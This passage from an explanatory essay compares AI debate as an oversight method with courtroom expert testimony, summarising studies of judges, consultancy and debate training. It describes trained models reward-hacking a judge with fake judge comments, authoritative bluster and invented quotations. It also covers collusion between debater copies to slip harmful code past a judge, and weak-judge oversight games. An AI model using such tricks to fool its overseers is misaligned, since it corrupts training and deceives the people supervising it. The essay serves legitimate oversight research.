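A court can use twelve jurors, and a company could ask several people to judge the same AI debate. Taking a majority vote should help if each judge is right more often than not. If three judges decide independently and each is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 65% of the time. But if a shared misconception means each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 35% of the time.

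Carro and colleagues got their best human results by combining people's votes. They formed 72 groups of three from people who had read the same debate. The groups' accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it when a simple majority decided, and from 45.8% to 65.3% when confident people's votes counted for more.

The researchers assembled these juries afterwards from people in three of their experiments, so the jurors never met as a group. Weighted voting beat ordinary voting by only two groups out of 72. Using confidence is still plausible, because confidence after a debate carried some information. Among people who were at least 75% confident, 74% were right, compared with 61% of everyone in the same sample.

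Discussing a debate with each other didn't make judges more accurate. In a separate experiment, 127 people read a debate and then discussed it in small online groups for three to ten minutes. They were right 63.0% of the time before the discussion and 62.2% after it, but their confidence rose from 66 to 71. However, a few minutes of chat between strangers is a poor substitute for the jury deliberations that Diamond and her colleagues filmed in Arizona.

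Voudouris and colleagues proposed juries as a defence against judge hacking, as long as the judges have different biases. The experiments with AI judges give this some support. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, being in the minority seems to have mattered more than being right. A judge who was the only one with the right answer gave it up during discussion 26% of the time, while a judge who was the only one with the wrong answer gave it up 18% of the time.

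Discussion raised the accuracy of judges on panels of seven different models from 58.3% to 64.3%, but didn't improve panels of identical models. The researchers had also given the judges on the mixed panels different demographic identities, so it's unclear which kind of variety helped. Larger panels weren't reliably more accurate than smaller ones.

None of these experiments tests a jury against a debater that is trying to exploit it. Carro and colleagues point out that their debaters argued fixed statements, so their results cover average questions, not the worst ones a hostile debater could steer towards.

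### Consultancy is not a neutral expert

Many of these experiments compare debate with consultancy, in which a single partisan advises the judge without an opponent. In the usual version, the researchers make the consultant defend the false answer half the time. German judges don't tell court-appointed experts what to conclude, so debate's victories over consultancy are not evidence that adversarial procedure works better than the German system.

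Rahman and colleagues report that judges were right in about 84% of consultancy sessions when the consultant argued for the true answer, but in only about 37% when it argued for the false one. With debate, they were right 70% of the time. If judges had responded in the same way, a consultant who always argued for the true answer would have easily beaten debate, and one who did so about 70% of the time would have matched it.

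Kenton and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that consultancy is probably a weak baseline for this reason. They said a clear advantage over a judge who answers alone would be strong evidence for debate, but they didn't find one across their tasks. The researchers who designed consultancy meant it as a worst case, not as a neutral inquiry.

A fair test of debate against neutral advice would use one adviser built from the same model as the debaters. The adviser would choose its own answer, give the best evidence on both sides, say how confident it was and answer the judge's questions. In the solvent case, it might say that the solvent probably caused the disease, put the probability at 65%, and volunteer that workers in the main study had much higher exposure. The judge should read about as much text as in the debate, and the adviser should have as much computing power as the two debaters together.

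Researchers would need to report results separately for the cases where the adviser is wrong, because an adviser that was nearly always right would make almost any method look good. They should also test an adviser with a hidden reason to mislead, since people supervising a very capable model can't assume that it is honest. None of the experiments described here compares debate with such an adviser.

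Open consultancy partly resembles the use of a court-appointed expert, because the consultant argues for the answer it thinks is right rather than one assigned to it. But it has no duty to mention the evidence against that answer. In the 2024 experiments by Kenton and colleagues, AI judges were equally convinced by such a consultant whether it had chosen the right answer or the wrong one. Critics of German procedure warned of this kind of deference when they called such experts "secret judges".

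The DeepMind team also tried open debate, in which one debater chooses which answer to defend and its opponent argues for the other. Judges accepted right answers a little less often but rejected wrong ones much more often. Whether the gain outweighs the loss depends on how often the first debater chooses the right answer.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a judge accepts 85% of a model's answers, right or wrong, when the model argues unopposed. With an opponent present, the judge accepts 80% of right answers and 55% of wrong ones. If the model is right 80% of the time, the judge is correct in 71% of cases without the opponent and 73% with it. If the model is right 95% of the time, the figures are about 82% and 78%. The opponent then lowers the judge's average accuracy, but the judge still rejects three times as many wrong answers. Elasky and colleagues argue that approving a wrong answer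 does more harm in training than rejecting a right one, because it teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable. On that view, the opponent may be worth having even when the model is right 95% of the time.

Their own study is the best evidence here that a second speaker helps even when the first isn't forced to lie, because its baseline was open consultancy. The results support adding a capable critic in three of the five pairings. A German litigant who asks the court for a second expert hopes for a similar benefit, and neither expert has to take a side.

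*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) describes another possible comparison, which gives the judge more control. A person questions a single model, but only the checks that the person carries out count as evidence, however eloquent the model is. The person accepts the claim after enough checks have passed and rejects it as soon as one fails.

One of their examples is a conference schedule that a model has labelled conflict-free. Suppose it has to meet 40 requirements and breaks ten. Each check of a randomly chosen requirement has a 25% chance of exposing the problem, so the schedule has about a 4% chance of passing 11 checks. But if the person checking wrongly fails a requirement that is met 2% of the time, a perfect schedule has about a 20% chance of being rejected over the same 11 checks. If the schedule breaks only one requirement, it would take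 more than 100 random checks to catch the problem as reliably, so the organiser would do better to check all 40 requirements.

Zhang and colleagues prove limits on both kinds of error, but the proofs require knowing in advance how likely a false claim is to pass each check and how reliable the person is. They tested the idea only with AI models in both roles, and the answers that the checking model accepted at once were more accurate than the rest for only some pairs of models. This method resembles an inquisitorial court more than consultancy does, since the judge decides what to examine and doesn't have to trust the speaker. But it needs a claim that breaks into parts a person can check against fixed records. A schedule can be checked this way, but whether a doubled rate of disease among other workers explains one woman's kidney failure probably can't.

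## How training a model to win differs from hiring an expert

A lawyer who hires an epidemiologist can prepare her for cross-examination, and working for one side may bias her judgment, but she already had her education and most of her opinions before she was hired. Training an AI debater to win changes the debater itself in whatever ways help it win.

Training can spread any trick that exploits a judge's consistent mistakes until it appears in nearly all of an AI debater's answers, though the debater can't learn to cause random mistakes. An expert witness who finds such a trick can use it only in the trials where she testifies.

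### Selecting the most persuasive arguments

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) applied a mild form of this pressure without changing the models. In their main tests, each debater wrote 16 versions of its argument, and another model picked the one that seemed most likely to convince a judge. Lawyers do something similar when they interview several experts and call the most favourable one.

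The debaters argued about stories that the judge couldn't read, and software verified their quotes. The researchers ran a tournament among 20 debaters and measured each one's persuasiveness by how often a judge chose its side, which doesn't require knowing the right answers. Debaters won more often when they argued for the right answer, and this advantage was larger for the more persuasive ones. Judges therefore became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive.

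Selecting consultants for persuasiveness instead made judges less accurate, because consultants defending wrong answers improved more than those defending right ones. Khan and colleagues suggest that the models' earlier training had already made them good at defending right answers, leaving more room to improve at defending wrong ones. With the most persuasive speakers, AI judges were right 76% of the time after debates and 54% after consultancies, compared with 48% without help.

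When human judges chose the wrong side of a debate, it was most often because the debater with the right answer had argued poorly, usually by picking weak quotes. More skill on both sides would help in those cases. But the researchers warn that without verified quotes, a debater with the wrong answer could invent another version of the story. An expert witness has more freedom to misdescribe a study to a jury than these debaters had to misdescribe the story.

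### Training debaters against copies of themselves

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) went further and trained a small open model, Llama 3 8B, to win debates about the same kind of hidden story. At each turn the model wrote two speeches, and the researchers played out the rest of the debate from each. They then trained the model to prefer speeches that left the judge more confident in its side. The judge was a version of GPT-4 Turbo that they had trained on people's verdicts, partly because the original agreed with consultants 72% of the time.

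The judge's accuracy rose by four percentage points as the debaters were trained to win, although nobody had told them which answers were right. Training a consultant raised the judge's approval of the consultant from 36% to 50% but didn't make the judge more accurate.

The two kinds of training also taught different habits. By the end of training, the debater quoted 96% more words from the story than at the start. The consultant seemed to quote less, and 98% of the quoted material in its second speech repeated its first. The debaters that did best with the judge used in training also did best with GPT-4o, which they hadn't trained against (a correlation of 0.98). For consultants the correlation was only 0.51, which suggests they had learned tricks that worked mainly on one judge. But OpenAI made both judges, so a debater's trick could have worked on both because they shared a weakness.

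Arnesen and colleagues then tried to find out how much the debaters' replies to each other contributed.

| What the judge read | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant, with the right answer half the time | 68% |
| Two consultants separately, one for each answer, with the judge's ratings combined | 72% |
| Two consultants side by side, neither replying to the other | 75% |
| A debate with replies | 77% |

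The judge was nine points more accurate with debate than with consultancy, but seven of those points appeared without any replies. The judge was also just as accurate after one round of debate, when neither side could respond, as after two. Either these debaters were bad at refuting each other or the judge couldn't use their refutations. Both explanations cast doubt on the claim that an opponent's attack exposes a lie, though a larger model might refute better than this one did.

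### When a judge's approval is the only reward

In these experiments, the researchers assigned the answers. But in Google DeepMind's 2026 training experiment, by Kenton and colleagues, the generator found its own answer to a mathematics problem, and a critic then attacked that answer. The problems resembled those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a difficult contest for school students. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, could solve about two-thirds of them. The stronger model in training started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

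The researchers had an answer key but used it in training for only one comparison run, which rewarded correct answers directly. Otherwise, they used it to measure what the model had learned from the judge's rewards. In the baseline, the same judge evaluated the generator's answers without a critic.

Without a critic, accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% and then fell, while the judge's approval kept rising. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed close to that. Rewarding correct answers directly gave a peak of 77.3%, so the critic recovered about 45% of the peak accuracy lost by relying on the judge. Kenton and colleagues consider avoiding the later decline more important than the higher peak. That seems right, because a company with no answer key can't see when accuracy has peaked and so wouldn't know when to stop training.

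The generator trained without a critic learned crude tricks. It declared problems flawed, wrote in an authoritative tone and inserted comments made to look as if they came from the judge or a critic. These fake comments appeared about 90% of the time when training was 30% complete, and almost always by 60%. During training, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. A generator trained against a critic still took mathematical shortcuts but did not develop the same deceptive habits.

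Tricks like these may be easier to learn than mathematics. When the researchers trained on only a fifth of the problems, skill at pleasing the judge carried over to new problems better than skill at solving them did. They suggest this is because a judge makes the same kinds of mistake on many problems, while each problem needs its own mathematics.

The critic had to keep learning too. In preliminary tests, training with a fixed critic worked no better than training without one, probably because the generator can learn to exploit a fixed critic's weaknesses along with the judge's. An expert witness who testified the same way in every trial would have the same problem if the other side could rehearse against him thousands of times.

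### What the critic learned

Kenton and colleagues told most of their critic models to be an "honest broker" who confirms correct solutions and points out only important errors. Early in training, critics often conceded that a solution was right. Later they rarely did, because conceding earned no reward. They found steps the generator had skipped, but also complained about trivial ambiguities, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. Critics behaved the same way whether the instructions asked for honesty or for the strongest possible attack.

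Rewards could also override bad instructions. When the researchers told the generator to give wrong answers, it did so at first, but training eventually made it about as accurate as a generator with ordinary instructions. They describe this as a fairly mild test. A model with an aim of its own might be harder to correct than one following an instruction that lowers its reward.

The critic behaved much worse when the researchers weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning before it answered and limiting its response to under fifty words. It invented quotations, falsely accused the generator of misreading the problem, and wrote in bold type and capitals. Letting the generator reply helped considerably. The weakened judge became nearly as accurate as a normal judge that read no reply, even though the generator also started using capitals and accusing the critic. The judge seems to have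 paid more attention to the mathematics when it read both sides, which mildly supports letting an expert answer an attack.

Truthful persuasion was surprisingly hard to learn. In a separate test, the researchers rewarded a critic for leading the judge to the correct verdict, whether or not the generator was right. The critic improved slowly, although the same model quickly learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones when rewarded only for that. A critic that knew the answer could still fail to convince a noisy or stubborn judge.

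These results have several weaknesses. The researchers combined three runs without a critic and four with one, and had only one run that used the answer key for rewards. They also counted several attempts at the same problem as independent, which they acknowledge overstates their statistical certainty. In debate training, they made each adjustment to the model a quarter as large as in the baseline, and used only half of each batch to train the generator. Slower training could itself delay the point at which the model learns to exploit the judge, so it may explain part of debate's apparent stability. The debate runs also needed limits of up to 150 words on the critic, because its unlimited attacks had overwhelmed the judge in earlier tests.

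Kenton and colleagues also describe another team's concurrent experiment, in which debate training on easier problems improved accuracy in mathematics but taught critics to exploit the judge. Training can therefore improve a model's problem solving while making its debates less informative to the judge.

### As the debaters pull further ahead

A future judge may be much further behind the debaters than these judges were. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) studied this gap by having models of different ability play games in which one side supervises and the other tries to get past it. In its version of debate, the judge is the supervisor, and the debaters succeed when the judge picks the wrong answer.

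They rated general ability with the Elo system from chess, using scores from a public ranking of chatbots. A model rated *A* should win a share 1/(1 + 10^((*B* − *A*)/400)) of direct comparisons with a model rated *B*, so a model 400 points ahead should win about 91%.

More capable judges did better, but more capable debaters did not convince the judge of wrong answers more often. This held in three of the four sets of questions, and in the fourth neither side's ability made much difference. If both debaters improve together, the true answer is better defended as well as the false one. Khan and colleagues had even found that more persuasive debaters made judges more accurate. But in another of the games, where one model hides a malicious change in a program and another inspects the code, more capable attackers succeeded more often.

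Engels and colleagues then estimated what would happen if a trusted model supervised a slightly stronger one, which then supervised a still stronger one, until the last was 400 points above the first. Small risks add up because every step has to succeed. The estimated chance of success was 51.7% for debate and between 9.4% and 13.5% for the other three games, and it fell with larger gaps.

Debate did far better than the alternatives in this comparison, but a method that fails almost half the time wouldn't be safe by itself. The estimate also extrapolates from models that nobody had trained against the judge, and assumes that the debaters really oppose each other. The lack of such training matters because, as the critics trained at Google DeepMind show, a debater can learn through training to find weaknesses in a judge that greater general ability alone might not reveal. The experiments in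 *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* suggest that a more capable opponent helps only if it knows something the judge doesn't.

### A verdict or a better model

A court holds a trial because it needs a verdict in that case, whereas debate training uses the verdict mainly to adjust the model. In a post about their experiment, Kenton and colleagues explain that users of the trained model see only the generator's first answer, without any critique. They compare the critic to a "highly motivated defense attorney" who attacks the solution whether or not it is right. They accept that the critic may lie, as long as training against it produces better solutions.

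This makes individual mistakes less serious than in court, where a plaintiff may lose her only chance of compensation if an expert's bluff fools the jury. When a critic's bluff fools the judge in training, one solution gets a lower reward than it deserves, and the generator may still learn to explain the next one more clearly. But a bluff that works consistently will distort training in the same direction every time, and training has no appeal court to review it.

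The experiment doesn't show whether practising both roles makes a model more misleading when it later answers users alone. The researchers measured the model's accuracy in mathematics and left the effect of debate training on deception to future work.

### Two copies of one model

The woman in the solvent case may face a toxicologist who is much more experienced than her epidemiologist. Two copies of a model have the same general ability, and researchers can swap their sides to check whether one position is easier to defend. This is an advantage of AI debate, because a contest is less likely to reveal the truth when the weaker speaker defends it.

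Two debaters of equal ability can still be in unequal positions. In Google DeepMind's version of debate, the critic reads the solution before deciding how to attack it, while the generator has to prepare for every possible attack. Kenton and colleagues think this gives the critic a clear advantage. They partly welcome it, because a solution then has to be very convincing to win. But it may cause the judge to reject correct solutions that are hard to explain.

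Irving likened debate to self-play in chess and Go, according to Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth*. But a fallible judge, rather than the rules of the game, decides who wins a debate, so two copies of a model that debate each other for long enough may only get better at pleasing the judge.

AI debate is at a disadvantage when both debaters are copies of one model, because they share errors. A model might give 20 wrong answers out of 100, 12 through careless slips and 8 because its training data contained a false belief. A second copy that checks the work can catch the slips. If its role is to attack, it will also object to the other 8, but it won't know why they are wrong, and its objections may sound no better than those it makes against correct answers. A lawyer can look for an expert from another school of thought, and AI developers could use models from different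 companies, though this would make the two sides less equal.

The copies might also collude. The usual reward discourages this, because no agreement between them can raise both scores. Collusion becomes a danger if the copies have a goal besides the score, such as getting a harmful program past the judge. The critic could then deliberately leave the harmful part out of its critique, even though this lowers its reward.

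Kenton and colleagues hope to begin with models that don't yet aim to collude, then use training to make betraying the other debater more rewarding than helping it. This could plausibly work for new models, but it offers little protection against a model that already aims to collude. Copies of the same model are also well suited to colluding, because each can probably predict what the other would do without any communication. Hired experts can hold back from criticizing each other out of professional courtesy, but an epidemiologist and a toxicologist who have never met would find it much harder to coordinate a deception.

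### Neither side is poorer

Two debaters can have the same computing power, documents and word limit. This removes one of the most serious objections to the courts, which is that they favour the side that can pay more.

Equal resources also have a disadvantage. A litigant with a hopeless claim may struggle to find a lawyer willing to spend much on it, so some bad arguments never reach a jury. When researchers assign debaters opposite answers, the false answer always gets an advocate as capable and well equipped as the true one. Letting the generator choose its answer reduces this problem, but the critic must still attack the answer even when it is right.

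### Debates that researchers can repeat and score

Scoring debates on questions with known answers gives researchers a track record and lets them test which rules work best. They can repeat the same debate with a different judge, a shorter word limit or a different speaking order and compare the results. A court can't rerun the solvent trial with a better toxicologist to see if the jury changes its mind. The ability to repeat debates is probably the strongest reason to expect AI debate to improve faster than trials have.

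Researchers at Google DeepMind, for example, could see that an unlimited critic was hacking the judge, and could change the rules before anyone relied on the model.

The need for an answer key is also the main limitation. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute told Quanta Magazine that the 2024 tests had clearly right or wrong answers, while many real questions are complicated or need nuance. Kenton and colleagues accept that sycophantic or merely plausible arguments may be harder to detect on such questions. They suggest that a more powerful model could replace the answer key while smaller models train. That would extend the tests to questions of judgment, but the more powerful model could make the same mistakes as the judge. There is also no more powerful model to check debates between the most capable ones.

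### More persuasive than any advocate

The skilled speakers jurors have had to resist have always been human. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with people who persuade for sport or for a living. Participants rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI model, and rated it again. The table shows how far each group of people moved participants' opinions, compared with a chat about an unrelated topic, and how much further AI moved them.

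| Human persuaders | Shift they produced | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The debaters included four world champions. They had chosen the topics, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. As coaching, 43 of them practised against the AI and saw what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. None of the 275 people in the first two studies had an estimated effect as large as the AI's. In a separate test, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to charity. AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for professional fundraisers.

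The AI's lead came largely from how much it wrote. It averaged 294 words per reply and answered almost immediately, while the coached debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with them. The limits also cut its checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and people could barely tell when a speaker's claims were false.

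This is worrying for AI debate, though the evidence is somewhat indirect. Each participant heard from one persuader with no opponent, so the experiment resembles consultancy. The topics were policy questions, so a change of opinion wasn't necessarily a mistake. Equal word limits would also prevent either debater from winning through volume alone.

A word limit doesn't make false claims harmless, though. Suppose each debater has 120 words, and one uses them to make 12 false claims that each take 40 words to refute. The opponent would need 480 words to answer them all. Irving and colleagues' rule that one exposed flaw loses the debate would solve this, because the opponent could use all 120 words on the clearest falsehood. Without that rule, a judge may count the 11 unanswered claims in the debater's favour.

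Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. That is reassuring about elections, but in training the judge gives the reward right after reading the debate, before the effect has had time to fade.

### Trials have other purposes

Court procedures serve other goals besides finding the truth. US courts often exclude evidence that the police obtained illegally, even when it is reliable. After a jury acquits someone, prosecutors generally can't bring the same charge again, even if better evidence appears. Criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt to avoid convicting innocent people, even though this lets some guilty people go free. People may also accept losing more readily if they had their own lawyer and a chance to answer the other side.

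Americans may therefore have good reasons to keep adversarial procedure even if it is worse at finding facts. Gross defended some of its inefficiency because it discourages lawsuits, and Freedman defended its main parts as constitutional rights. The long survival of adversarial procedure is thus weak evidence that it is the best way to find the truth. German courts prefer to appoint one expert partly to save money, so their preference is equally weak evidence against adversarial procedure.

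A developer running AI debates has fewer obligations to the debaters than a court has to litigants. The developer can reopen a verdict a year later, run the debate again with the sides reversed, or make a debater lose over a single false statement. A court that did this would be unfair to litigants, even if it made fewer mistakes.

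## Rules that restrain the contest in court and in AI debate

Courts limit how lawyers can use opposing experts. Judges keep some testimony from the jury, experts have to disclose their reasons before trial, and some courts appoint a neutral expert or question both sides' experts together.

Some of these rules may make experts' testimony more accurate, while others only make jurors believe it more, which does harm unless the expert is right. The two effects are easy to confuse because researchers running a mock trial can count how many jurors an expert persuades but often can't tell whether the testimony was accurate.

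### Keeping evidence from the jury

In the solvent case, the plaintiff's epidemiologist might rely on a sound study of other workers and still go too far by testifying that the solvent definitely caused this woman's disease.

Rule 702 allows a judge to exclude such an opinion. But *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702* (Capra, 2024) reports that many judges admitted experts despite a thin factual basis or a misapplied method, and left jurors to weigh those weaknesses. Capra is a law professor and the reporter to the committee that drafts the rules. An amendment that took effect in December 2023 added the "more likely than not" standard of proof to the rule's text. It also calls for judges to consider whether the opinion stays within what the method supports.

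The committee considered a ban on overstated conclusions. Capra had collected court decisions and found overstatement by forensic experts in about 25% of reported federal criminal cases. He also cites a survey in which 84% of lawyers said they considered an expert's firm support for their position important when choosing whom to hire, and 64% of experts thought willingness to draw firm conclusions helped them get hired. The Justice Department opposed the ban, saying its own guidelines for forensic witnesses would limit overstatement. Others foresaw endless arguments about whether a word like "definitely" was too strong. The committee dropped the ban, and its official note instead advises forensic experts not to claim complete certainty when their method is subjective.

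The evidence that this screening improves verdicts is weak. According to the committee's notes to *Rule 702* (2023) of the Federal Rules of Evidence, judges reject expert testimony only in exceptional cases, and an opinion can be reliable enough to admit even if it is wrong. Judges can therefore admit testimony from two experts who contradict each other.

Suppose 80 of 100 expert opinions are sound and 20 are flawed. If a judge excludes 30% of each, jurors hear fewer opinions, but 20% of those they hear are still flawed. If the judge instead excludes half the flawed opinions and a tenth of the sound ones, the flawed share falls to about 12%. Stricter screening therefore helps only if judges can tell sound opinions from flawed ones, which the judges in Kovera's experiments failed to do.

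The 2023 amendment may not have changed much either. Capra admits that rule writers never know whether courts will follow their rules. Eighteen months after the amendment took effect, *Unpacking Rule Changes on Expert Testimony*, by the plaintiffs' law firm DiCello Levitt, reported that lawyers and judges still disagreed about whether the rule had substantially changed.

Under Rule 403, a judge may exclude relevant evidence if its value as proof is much smaller than the danger that it will confuse or mislead jurors, prejudice them unfairly or waste time. For example, a film of the plaintiff's dialysis could be accurate and still lead jurors to decide causation out of sympathy.

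### Should AI debaters follow the rules of evidence?

In *Parallels Between AI Safety by Debate and Evidence Law*, Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who works on AI policy, suggests borrowing rules from evidence law for AI debate. He argues that trials are among the few high-stakes debates that aim at the truth. Courts admit relevant evidence by default, so their exceptions amount to a list of arguments that courts have learned from long experience are likely to mislead human fact-finders. For example, courts restrict arguments that someone probably did something because of their character, reports of statements made outside court, and attacks on a witness's religious beliefs. O'Keefe thinks researchers could watch for such arguments in AI debates, train debaters not to use them, or have a mediator remove them before the judge sees them.

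One reader questioned whether the rules had evolved towards truth, since they might instead serve the legal system's other purposes, and the people who changed them might have been wrong about what leads to bad verdicts. O'Keefe replied that truth is the rules' stated aim, and that this explains both the low bar for admitting evidence and most of the exceptions. He acknowledged that a few rules protect something else, such as the relationship between lawyer and client. But he thought courts mostly pursue their other goals by other means, such as time limits on lawsuits and the high standard of proof for convictions.

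This answer is fairly convincing about what the rules are for, but it doesn't address the second half of the objection. Drafters who care only about the truth can still misjudge jurors, and courts seldom learn which verdicts were wrong, so their long experience may have taught them less than O'Keefe assumes. A commenter on *Parallels Between AI Safety by Debate and Evidence Law* welcomed the idea but warned that rules specialised for deciding whether someone committed a crime may not generalise to AI debate. AI judges may also have weaknesses that juries don't. Wordy critiques misled the judge at Google DeepMind, and a ban on character evidence wouldn't have stopped them.

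The easiest tricks to filter would be those that can be recognised without knowing the right answer. The generator that Kenton and colleagues trained without a critic inserted fake comments from the judge, and a program could delete these without understanding any mathematics. But a filter modelled on Rule 702 would have to decide whether a conclusion follows from the evidence, which is much the same problem the judge needs help with. A stronger model could do the filtering, but people would need a reason to trust it. Debaters might also learn in training to get past any fixed filter.

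Some of the courts' tests don't carry over to AI debate. One sign of reliability listed in the notes to Rule 702 is that experts did their research independently of the lawsuit instead of forming an opinion in order to testify. An AI debater would always fail this test because it produces all its arguments for the debate.

### Duties and penalties

A witness who knowingly lies under oath commits perjury. A perjury charge is a real threat to an expert who invents a laboratory result, but much less of one to an expert who slants an opinion. If the toxicologist testifies that 40 units of solvent couldn't have harmed the plaintiff's kidneys, a prosecutor would have to prove that he didn't believe his own testimony.

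Since 1999, the English civil procedure rules have also put an expert's duty to help the court above any obligation to the people who instruct or pay the expert. Experts must confirm in their reports that they understand this duty, and they risk proceedings for contempt of court if they sign a false statement without honestly believing it.

An expert's duty to the court may restrain those tempted to slant their opinions deliberately. Experts who drift towards their client without noticing will probably sign believing they have met the duty. In Short's small experiment, reminding people of the duty made no significant difference. The signature could therefore make a judge trust an expert more without changing the expert's opinion.

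In AI debate, an instruction to be honest corresponds to this duty, and a deduction from the debater's reward corresponds to the punishment for perjury. If a certain kind of lie raises the expected reward by 0.2, and occasional thorough checks catch one such lie in 50, the deduction must be more than 10 for such lies to lower the expected reward. A court might consider a penalty 50 times the gain unjust, but a developer has no duty to punish a debater proportionately.

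When Boudreau and McCubbins fined student experts for lying, the experimenter caught every lie. In an AI debate, a penalty discourages only the falsehoods that checkers can detect. If checkers often miss a particular kind of lie, training could push debaters towards it.

### Disclosure before trial

An expert in a US federal court can state an opinion without first giving the facts behind it. This would be unfair to an opponent who didn't already know those facts. The notes to *Rule 705* of the Federal Rules of Evidence explain that other rules, including the one that requires a signed report, make each side disclose the basis and reasons for its experts' opinions before trial.

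After receiving the epidemiologist's report, the manufacturer's toxicologist has time to look up the main study it relies on and find out how much solvent the workers in it handled. The manufacturer's lawyer can then ask about this in cross-examination. But the opinions of specialists a lawyer decided not to call usually stay hidden.

In many AI debates, the closest counterpart is software that verifies quotations, but it can't stop a debater from misusing a genuine passage. For example, a debater could quote "no increase in kidney disease" from a sentence about people who had used the solvent for less than a month. Its opponent can expose this by quoting the rest of the sentence, if it can read the study and has enough words left.

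A talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, describes asking debaters to support factual claims with evidence such as links to scientific papers or code that the judge can run. Running code is a stronger check than reading a genuine quotation, because the judge can see whether the code produces the result the debater claimed. Most questions about one woman's kidneys, though, can't be checked this way.

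AI developers could require much fuller disclosure than courts do. They could log every document a debater opens and give the log to its opponent before the debate. If the debater had found an unfavourable study and left it out, the opponent could find it through the log. A lawyer would object to sharing such a record because it would reveal how they were preparing the case, but an AI debater has no client confidences to protect.

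### Why judges rarely appoint a neutral expert

Under Rule 706 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a judge can appoint an expert whom the parties agree on, or one of the judge's own choosing. In their notes to the rule, the drafters mention concern about lawyers who shop for experts and experts who sell their opinions. They also mention the objection that appointed experts acquire an "aura of infallibility" they don't deserve. The parties can still call their own experts alongside the appointed one.

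*Court-Appointed Experts* (Cecil and Willging, 1993) reports a survey of 537 federal trial judges, of whom 431 replied. Only 86 had ever appointed an expert under the rule, 45 of them just once. Yet 87% of those who answered a further question thought such experts were likely to help in at least some cases. Twenty years later, *Court-Appointed Neutral Economic Experts* (Sidak, 2013) still called the procedure "rarely employed", although a judge had recently appointed Sidak in a patent case.

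Cecil and Willging asked 81 judges why courts so rarely appointed experts. Fifty thought of an appointment as an extraordinary step, and 39 mentioned respect for the adversarial system. Judges less often mentioned practical difficulties, such as finding a suitable person, paying for one when a party was poor, and noticing the need too late. Of 45 judges who had appointed an expert only once, 20 had done so just before or during a trial or hearing.

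One of their cases shows how a neutral expert can help. Two groups of distinguished experts disagreed bitterly about whether a planned school for disabled children would stand on an earthquake fault. The judge could have ruled that the plaintiffs hadn't proved the danger, but he thought this would be unfair because the defendants had blocked tests that might have proved it. He appointed an expert, who recommended specific tests, and the tests ruled the danger out. The expert helped mainly by identifying the missing evidence, which the judge had the power to order, unlike a judge who can only read an AI debate.

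Court-appointed experts are very influential. Of 58 judges who described the outcome of a case, 51 said it was consistent with the expert's advice and two said it wasn't. In the other five cases, the expert had only explained the issues or was one influence among several. Timmerbeil's figure of 56 out of 58 evidently counts those five as agreement. In one group of lawsuits over working conditions, a court-appointed doctor examined each worker, and the juries followed the doctor's findings every time.

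Such agreement doesn't show that the experts were right. The experts' influence may also be smaller than it looks, since 21 of the 51 judges volunteered that the expert's opinion wasn't the only or most important factor.

The possibility that a judge will appoint a neutral expert may improve accuracy. One judge who had never appointed one found that raising the subject led lawyers either to settle or to tone down their experts' positions. An extreme opinion becomes risky if a neutral expert might contradict it in front of the jury. Developers might get a similar effect by having an independent model review a random sample of AI debates, provided that the debaters couldn't tell which debates would be reviewed.

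English civil courts can order the parties to use a single joint expert. Both sides instruct the same person, usually split the fee, and need the court's permission to call anyone else on that issue. This removes the expert's temptation to please one client and costs less, which helps when the claim is small. But if the joint expert misreads a study, there may be no second expert to notice the mistake.

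In an AI debate, the judge could consult a third model that neither debater controls. If judges followed its advice as often as courts follow appointed experts, the result would be about as trustworthy as the third model, and the debate would add little. If one model replaced both debaters, as a single joint expert replaces the two sides' experts, the judge would depend entirely on that model.

### Questioning both experts together

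Australian courts often hear opposing experts together, a practice called concurrent evidence or, informally, "hot-tubbing". The experts usually meet beforehand without the lawyers and write a joint statement of where they agree and disagree. In court they sit together while the judge leads them through the disagreements. They can comment on each other's answers and question each other, and the lawyers can also ask questions. English civil courts have formally allowed the practice since 2013.

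In the solvent case, the joint statement might record that both experts think the solvent can damage kidneys and disagree only about whether the plaintiff's dose was high enough. The judge could ask the toxicologist where his threshold of 50 units comes from, then immediately ask the epidemiologist whether she accepts that source. The toxicologist might be able to bluff a lawyer, but bluffing would be harder with another scientist sitting beside him.

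This could make testimony more accurate as well as easier to follow. But most support for the practice comes from judges and lawyers who have used it and liked it, and they seldom know whether they reached the right result. A forceful expert might also dominate a cautious one. Australian civil trials usually have no jury, so a method that suits an experienced judge who has read both reports may not suit jurors hearing about toxicology for the first time.

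AI debate already resembles concurrent evidence in that the debaters know the subject and reply to each other without lawyers, but it mostly lacks the joint statement. Debaters have little reason to admit common ground unless the rules reward them for it. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe an idea from OpenAI's research in late 2019, which was to cross-examine an earlier copy of a debater. This exposes contradictions on one side but doesn't show where the two sides agree.

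### Experts who don't know who hired them

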